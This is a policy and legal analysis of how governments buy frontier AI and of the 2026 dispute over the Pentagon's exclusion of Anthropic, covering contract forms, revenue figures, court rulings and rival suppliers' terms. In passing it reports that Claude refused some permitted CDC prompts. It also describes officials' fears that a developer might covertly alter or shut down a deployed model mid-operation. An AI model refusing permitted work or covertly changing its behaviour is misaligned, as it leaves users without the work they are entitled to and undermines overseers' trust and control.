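# Government procurement of frontier AI and its effect on state oversight

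## How governments buy frontier AI and how buying could affect oversight

Government procurement of frontier AI means armed forces, intelligence services and civilian agencies buying access to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The sellers are frontier developers, the few companies that train these models. In the United States they include Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Governments use the models to summarise documents, write software, search intelligence material and support military planning. These governments also set the rules developers must follow, so the state can be both a developer's customer and its supervisor.

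An agency usually buys the right to send requests to a model and rarely gets a copy it can use freely. The model may run on the developer's servers, in a commercial cloud or on a government network. Both the contract and the developer's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses, apply to the agency, so the parties have to agree on which prevails. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, even one the usage policy prohibits.

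### Three routes to an agency

Governments buy frontier AI most visibly through direct contracts with developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each is worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may pay much less. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools instead of answering one question. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the awards run for two years.

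Agencies can also order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products whose prices and basic terms the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated in advance for the whole federal government. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to it in August 2025. An agency that orders this way avoids most of a fresh negotiation, but it starts from terms that GSA agreed. GSA's OneGov programme adds government-wide discounts. A day after the Schedule announcement, OpenAI signed a OneGov deal to charge federal agencies $1 per year for ChatGPT, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*.

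The remaining route is to buy from a prime contractor, which holds the government contract and builds another company's model into its own product. The CDAO said in its July 2025 announcement that models were already reaching military users inside the Maven Smart System (Palantir's software for battlefield intelligence and targeting), inside the Advana data platform, and through Ask Sage, the service behind an Army workspace for language models. The developer's agreement may be with the prime contractor alone. A developer that wants to enforce its usage policy, or an agency that wants to know how the developer tested the model, then has to go through the contractor. One department can use all three routes at once, so a new condition in a direct contract does not automatically apply to the same model inside another company's product.

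### Contract forms and security levels

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the Pentagon supplements with its own rules. Much of a FAR contract consists of default clauses that the parties cannot simply negotiate away, and two kinds matter when a developer and an agency disagree. The disputes clause requires a contractor that thinks the government has broken the contract to keep working while its claim is pending and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that commercial contracts seldom contain such a duty. The termination clauses let the government, but not the contractor, end the contract whenever it chooses ("termination for convenience"), though it must pay for the work done and some of the costs of stopping.

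Trope applies this to Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon programme for which Google built software to recognise objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked management to cancel the contract. Its terms are not public, but Google probably had no right to cancel, and a stoppage would have gone into the performance records that officials consult before awarding later contracts. Google continued the project and then declined to seek follow-on work. The practical time for a supplier under standard terms to leave is when the contract ends.

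An Other Transaction agreement is a contract form outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *Prototype Other Transactions*, in the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) guide for Pentagon buyers, describes one common type, which pays for prototype projects that bear directly on the effectiveness of the armed forces. Because an Other Transaction agreement is not legally a procurement contract, the FAR, the Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply to it, according to an American Bar Association publication (ABA 2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the parties can include, amend or omit clauses on termination, disputes, audit, payment and intellectual property, which are mandatory in ordinary procurements. The Public Contracting Institute's *Exploring OTAs* (2024) lists agency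 audit rights and basic whistleblower protections among the other requirements that do not apply.

Rules on spending public money and on the integrity of procurement still bind officials, who should also seek competition as far as practicable, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*. The governing statute also requires most agreements above $5 million to let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the records. The two sides negotiate the remaining terms. A developer can ask for a right to withdraw, or for its usage policy to bind the customer, and the Pentagon can ask for terms that rule these out.

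The CDAO did not name the contract form in its July 2025 announcement, but Anthropic described its own award as a prototype Other Transaction agreement. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon may award follow-on production work without a new competition, which favours companies that won prototype awards. If that work is done under a production contract, the FAR applies to it, as the Department of Defense (2023) noted in a rulemaking. A developer that started on negotiated terms can therefore later be subject to standard ones. The Pentagon is also deliberately expanding its use of Other Transactions. DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) lists "Maximize Flexible Contracting through Other Transactions" among the main points of the Pentagon's acquisition strategy.

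Security rules decide where a model may run. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the data are and how much harm their loss would do:

| Impact Level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled data |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including that of national security systems |
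| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |

The Pentagon merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others. Officials and suppliers also speak of a Level 7 for material above Secret. A classified deployment is one at Level 6 or higher. The level describes the security of the hosting and doesn't determine what users may ask the model to do.

### Oversight, and four ways buying could change it

Oversight of government AI purchases can mean the state's supervision of AI developers, through testing requirements, incident reporting, export controls and investigations. It can also mean supervision of the state's own use of AI by legislatures, courts, auditors and inspectors. A purchase can strengthen one and weaken the other. For example, if a government makes a developer drop its ban on using its model for mass surveillance, the state gains power over the developer and removes a limit on its own use of AI.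 Whether anyone supervises the surveillance then depends on the legislature and the courts.

The most familiar worry is that an agency will become dependent on one supplier, a problem known as vendor lock-in. Staff get used to one model, engineers build software around it, and security officials spend months clearing it for secret networks. Switching can then take so much work and money that the agency stays even on worse terms. The Pentagon has had this problem with weapons. Trope cites a 2006 report in which Congress's auditors found that the Army and the Air Force had less freedom to change their maintenance plans for equipment such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft because they lacked rights to the technical data. If frontier models work the same way, agencies will keep suppliers they have stated reasons to drop, exempt themselves from their own bans, or accept higher prices at renewal. Evidence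 that agencies can switch models quickly and at little expense would count against this prediction.

The Pentagon has offered some evidence that it can switch AI suppliers. In June 2026, about three months after excluding Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). That is fast compared with switching suppliers in aircraft maintenance. However, the Pentagon produced the count itself, during a public dispute, and gave no figure for the cost. Its wording also effectively admitted that it had relied on one supplier.

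Dependence on a supplier could lead a government to regulate it less strictly. Officials who need a model next month have a reason not to fine its developer or delay its next release, and a developer that works inside many departments has more chances to plead its case. Evidence of this effect would be a government treating its suppliers more leniently than comparable companies that sell it nothing, or treating the same company more leniently once a contract begins. Strict enforcement against a major supplier would be evidence against it, as would leniency that began before the purchases. One reason to doubt the effect is that the body that buys is often not the body that regulates. The Pentagon buys models for soldiers, for example, while the Commerce Department administers most controls on technology exports. Pressure from the buyer has to go through the White House or personal contacts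 to reach a regulator.

Competition may lead developers to loosen their usage policies to win or keep government business. A buyer with several similar models on offer can choose the one with the fewest restrictions, and each developer knows that refusing may only hand the work to a rival. There were signs of this competition after Google stepped back from Project Maven, when the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said, in remarks Trope quotes, that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. If competition does loosen policies, they should change around the time of contract talks, in the direction the buyer asked for, and most of all just after a competitor has refused. Limits that survive in a signed contract would be evidence against this explanation, as would a change that a company had already made for all its customers before any agency asked.

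Governments could use the same bargaining power to improve safety. A large customer can ask for things no statute requires, such as access for outside testers, prompt incident reports, or better protection against theft of the model, and a developer that adopts these measures for one customer may well keep them for everyone. If procurement works this way, we would expect contracts to contain safety terms that go beyond the law and developers to meet them. The case for procurement as a safety tool is weak if the terms serve only the buyer's convenience or politics, or if developers give up contracts rather than comply. GSA has already attached preferences to its purchases, saying in its Schedule announcement that it was focused on models that put truthfulness, accuracy and transparency first and are free of "ideological bias". This is evidence that a buyer will try to shape models, but not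 that it will ask for safety.

These effects can occur together, but dependence weakens leverage, because a government that cannot leave a supplier gains little by threatening to do so. A government with leverage can use it to seek looser usage policies or stronger safety conditions, depending on what its officials want.

The main difficulty in testing whether buying AI affects oversight is that a government that favours rapid adoption will buy a lot of AI and be slow to regulate it, even if neither decision influences the other. The American purchases of 2025 were made under such a government. GSA presented the Schedule additions as support for America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for speeding up AI, and described the aim as "widespread federal agency adoption". So the fact that Washington bought AI and regulated it lightly in the same period is very weak evidence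 that buying caused the light regulation. Better evidence would come from the order of events, from differences between suppliers and non-suppliers under one administration, from governments with other attitudes to AI, or from documents in which officials gave their reasons.

### What the contracts are worth to developers

The July 2025 awards allow a rough estimate of how much developers depend on the state for money. If the Pentagon spends up to the $200 million ceiling on each award, evenly over two years, each company would receive $100 million a year.

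Anthropic's securities filing gave its run-rate revenue as $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales the revenue of a short period up to twelve months, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than revenue over the past year. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November.

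The companies count revenue differently. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic's method lets it record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would have been about $70 billion in September, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

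| Measure of revenue | Annual figure | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate, October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, run rate, November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.20% |
| OpenAI, on Anthropic's method, September 2026 | $70 billion | 0.14% |

On any of these measures, the award is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites, and a year of Pentagon payments would cover about 19 hours of that. Neither company needs this contract to survive, and the Pentagon is far from being an anchor customer, a buyer whose early, large and steady orders make a supplier's business viable.

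The contracts were larger relative to revenue when the companies signed them. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times that of the same period in 2025, which was therefore roughly $2.5 billion. Nine months of payments at the contract ceiling would have been $75 million, or 3% of the 2025 figure. A young company would work to keep a customer that provided 3% of its revenue, and developers' bargaining position has probably improved a great deal since.

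The government has more leverage over an AI company than the value of its contracts alone would give it, because other customers, starting with government contractors, may follow its lead. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on national security grounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Even under that narrow reading, defence contractors have to keep Claude out of part of their work, and some may find it simpler to stop using it altogether.

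A dispute with the government could also hurt a company by damaging its reputation. In the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned that government actions could hurt its revenue and customer relationships (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). It said the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks freely in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is evidence of what Anthropic thought possible, not of lost sales. Its total revenue grew very quickly during the dispute, and in early December its shares stood 45% above their offering price.

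The state also controls access to some markets. Only the government can grant the security clearances that a company's staff and premises need for secret work, and without them a developer cannot serve classified users directly. GSA describes a place on its Schedule as "a trusted path into the federal marketplace". A first contract also creates the performance record that officials consult before awarding the next one. A developer that gives up $100 million a year may therefore also be giving up later, larger contracts whose value nobody can yet estimate.

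## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over two limits on use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Within a week the Pentagon had excluded the company as a supply chain risk. President Trump also told every other federal agency to stop using Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the designation as unprecedented. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion and reached opposite results.

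### How the dispute began

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed.

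Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its commercial one. Agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always excluded the two uses in dispute, but only by contract, since Anthropic cannot monitor or block the Pentagon's use of the model. With those limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then signed the July 2025 award. Lin found no sign that officials had considered the company a supply chain risk before the dispute became public in early 2026.

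In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this general policy. In a strategy memo that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The rule covered all suppliers, which supports the Pentagon's later claim that it excluded Anthropic over a contract term and not over the company's opinions. It also left officials little room to make an exception for Anthropic.

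Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated over the last two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance, trading draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not foresee, so a promise to stay within existing law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Better models could resolve his objection on autonomous warfare, but his objection on surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

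Anthropic's concessions are some evidence that a large buyer can get a developer to loosen its usage policy. The company made them during contract talks, and they moved its policy in the direction the Pentagon had asked for. But Anthropic kept the last two limits, even after Hegseth had spelled out the consequences of refusing to drop them.

### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

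Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the government might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The first threat implies that the military would be safer without Claude, and the second that it needs Claude too much to let the supplier decide. The two can be partly reconciled, because a customer that needs a product but distrusts its maker could reasonably either take control or leave. That explanation fails if the worry is sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software to the armed forces. Lin took the second threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really believe Anthropic would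 sabotage its systems.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him the power to order this boycott.

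The formal decision followed on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of it the next day. Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Michael set out the analysis behind the decision in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the outcome. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, sought a role in approving operational decisions and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while also serving as the Pentagon's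 negotiator.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought "we are very close here" on a contract. Government lawyers later told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. A signed contract would not have removed that danger, so if officials already feared it on 3 March, it is hard to see why Michael was still trying to sign a deal the next day.

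Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the formal designation. On the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the agency that manages the nuclear stockpile followed within days. Lin's order describes thirteen civilian agencies that cut off Claude or began to, many of which, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, have no national security role.

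The effects spread to private customers too. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic has reason to estimate high because it is suing over its losses, but the figure is still many times what the July 2025 award could have brought in.

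Nobody found out whether the estimate was right, because on 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. According to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an April opinion piece in National Review, the administration was reportedly complying and letting its employees and contractors use Claude.

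### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review designations under the 2018 law. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In the order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges wrote that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions". But they gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during the war with Iran than to a "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company.

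So from April one designation was suspended and the other was in force. The final rulings left the same split in place:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, among other things |
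| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice before exclusion | The Constitution required it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin held that Congress had written the 2010 law to stop covert attacks, such as a foreign supplier hiding malicious code in a military network, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was doing nothing like that. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures or explained to Congress why they would be inadequate, as the law requires. Anthropic, she found, should have had a chance to respond before losing its right to compete for federal work. She thought it could then easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could access a deployed model and switch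 it off.

Her finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, rested largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk of changes in new versions.

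However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law to cover anyone who may manipulate a product's design or operation so as to deny its function. Under this reading, shaping what Claude will and won't do counts as manipulation even if Anthropic has "noble intentions", because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

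The majority thought the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice was harmless because an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and answered them, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the contract term.

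Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, because the same sentence of the 2018 law lists it alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

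Both rulings can stand because the statutes' definitions differ. The narrower definition uses "adversary" and "subvert", which imply hostility, while the broader one uses "any person" and "manipulate", which need not. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The government had made the same argument in September, when it called the two designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

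Lin and the majority disagreed about the Constitution because they attributed nearly the same events to different causes, not because of the definitions. This may be partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was also reviewing orders that took Claude away from the housing regulator and barred defence contractors from using it in their civilian business. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a poor reason for those orders, though it is a plausible reason for removing a product from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority's view is supported by the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon moved against it only once it refused the term. But Anthropic had held to the same two limits for as long as it had worked with the Pentagon, and the threats began only after the disagreement reached the newspapers, which supports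 Lin's view.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company with a record of government service received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

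The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may do other business with Anthropic.

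### The case for the Pentagon, and Anthropic's answer

A commander needs to know before an operation starts that a tool will work. Anthropic decides through training how Claude behaves, and a model trained against certain uses may refuse a lawful order or stop halfway, even if nobody at the company means the military harm. In a passage quoted by Reuters, Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. A similar problem had already occurred on a small scale in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

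The Pentagon cannot solve the problem by testing one version of Claude and keeping it. Models improve so quickly that this version would soon be obsolete, or, as the majority put it, a system "trapped in amber". Each new version involves new training, during which the developer could build in limits the military does not know about.

Contractual limits can also cause trouble in the field, because someone has to decide whether an unusual case falls within them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A commander under attack may not have time to call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president,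 Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic might also add more limits later. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The argument about who should decide may be stronger still. Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and voters can remove the officials who carry them out, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, then what the armed forces can do depends on the ethics of whichever company has the best model that year, and a company with worse ethics than Anthropic's would have the same power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a vendor that missions depend on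 keeps control over lawful uses. According to Fox News, the Pentagon said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, so on this account the dispute was over who decides and had little to do with the two uses themselves.

Anthropic agreed with much of this. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The two limits were fixed and known in advance, so a commander could plan around them. He confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. In response to the fear of a shutdown, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot alter or switch off Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before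 use. The government offered no rebuttal. The Pentagon could also buy another model if it found the limits unacceptable.

I think that last point most weakens the designation, though not the decision to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon's arguments about reliability and control are all good reasons to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. The Pentagon answers that ending only its own contracts would have left Claude inside contractors' products. The majority accepted that checking contractors' uses one by one would have been slow and uncertain, and that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break". Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

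The reliability argument also applies to other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the hearing. But nobody can fully predict any frontier model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. If unpredictability and a developer's control over training are enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any of its AI suppliers. That would give it great power over their usage policies, which it could use to remove safety limits as easily as to demand them.

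The argument from democracy depends on legislatures and courts keeping the law up to date and being able to find out what agencies do with a model. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance has fallen behind. If so, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the tool. Still, Anthropic's limits were a weak substitute for public supervision, because a private company wrote them, could drop them at any time, and could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

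### What removing Claude showed about dependence

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the ban into contracts with industry. The period ended on 1 September. A department that expected sabotage would normally disconnect the product at once, but Trump and Hegseth gave the military up to six months, and Hegseth said Anthropic would "continue to provide" its services during that time. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The long deadline is a sign that the department depended on Anthropic's products. Officials most likely thought that a sudden withdrawal would do more harm than a few more months of Claude.

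Other evidence also suggests that the military valued the model. Hegseth praised it while threatening Anthropic, and he was willing to consider forcing the company to keep providing it. The reports about the Maduro operation suggest that commanders had access to it for some of their most sensitive work. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, and by April other parts of the government were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos.

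But the Pentagon reported in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic. Between 49 and 65 per cent of the 180-day period had passed by then, depending on the day of the report, so the department was slightly ahead of an even pace. It continued even though Lin had suspended one of the two designations and the government was reportedly letting staff use Claude. This counts against a strong form of vendor lock-in, in which the customer cannot leave even when its leaders want to.

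I would not rely heavily on the two-thirds figure, because it counts a workflow for drafting emails the same as one for planning strikes. People who have to replace many systems usually start with the easy ones, so the remaining third may have contained most of the difficult work. In the same litigation, the government argued that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her injunction. The Pentagon was moving its work elsewhere while at least some of the legal relationship continued.

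The cost is even less certain, and some of it fell on other companies. Trade associations told Lin's court of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They also said members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government because those products contained Claude or work done with its help. A department that buys through prime contractors can pass much of the expense of changing models on to them, at least until they raise their prices.

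Conditions were also unusually favourable for a switch. The order came from the president and the defence secretary, so no office could easily refuse. Several companies had comparable models, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Switching would probably be harder for an agency acting alone, or at a time when one developer was well ahead. The Pentagon showed that it could replace one frontier developer with others, but it did not try to do without frontier models, and it may depend on them as a group more than it depended on Anthropic.

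## The terms OpenAI, Google and other suppliers accepted

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had already made a similar deal, and Google signed one on 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. All of them accepted some version of the term that Anthropic had refused, but the other terms of their agreements differ.

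No complete contract is public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a few clauses and paraphrases others. Google published none of its agreement. The reported wording comes from The Information, a technology news site that cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the wording in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that a separate source confirmed only the "all lawful use" term.

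| Term | OpenAI | Google, as The Information reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" (published text) | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control (published text) | The model "should not be used for" them without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (published text, 2 March) | The model "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
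| Technical safeguards | OpenAI controls them (company's description) | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Hosting | Cloud only (company's description) | Includes Google's own infrastructure (company's statement) |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part (company's description) | Not reported |
| Company's power to object | It may terminate if the government breaks the contract (company's description) | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

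### Weapons and surveillance

OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The relevant Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). If that policy allows a weapon to fire without a person approving the shot, the clause allows it too. OpenAI's public promise that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons is therefore broader than the clause it published.

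The company relies on cloud-only deployment to close the gap, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected weapon could take instructions from a model in a data centre. Bloomberg Government points out that cloud networks can run automated decision systems. Such networks are also easier to cut off.

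Google's reported wording is weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the phrase "should not be used for" expresses disapproval but has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to make a decision between identifying a target and ordering fire, according to The Decoder. The condition "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply to mass surveillance as well as weapons, in which case Google did not object to such surveillance if an official supervises it.

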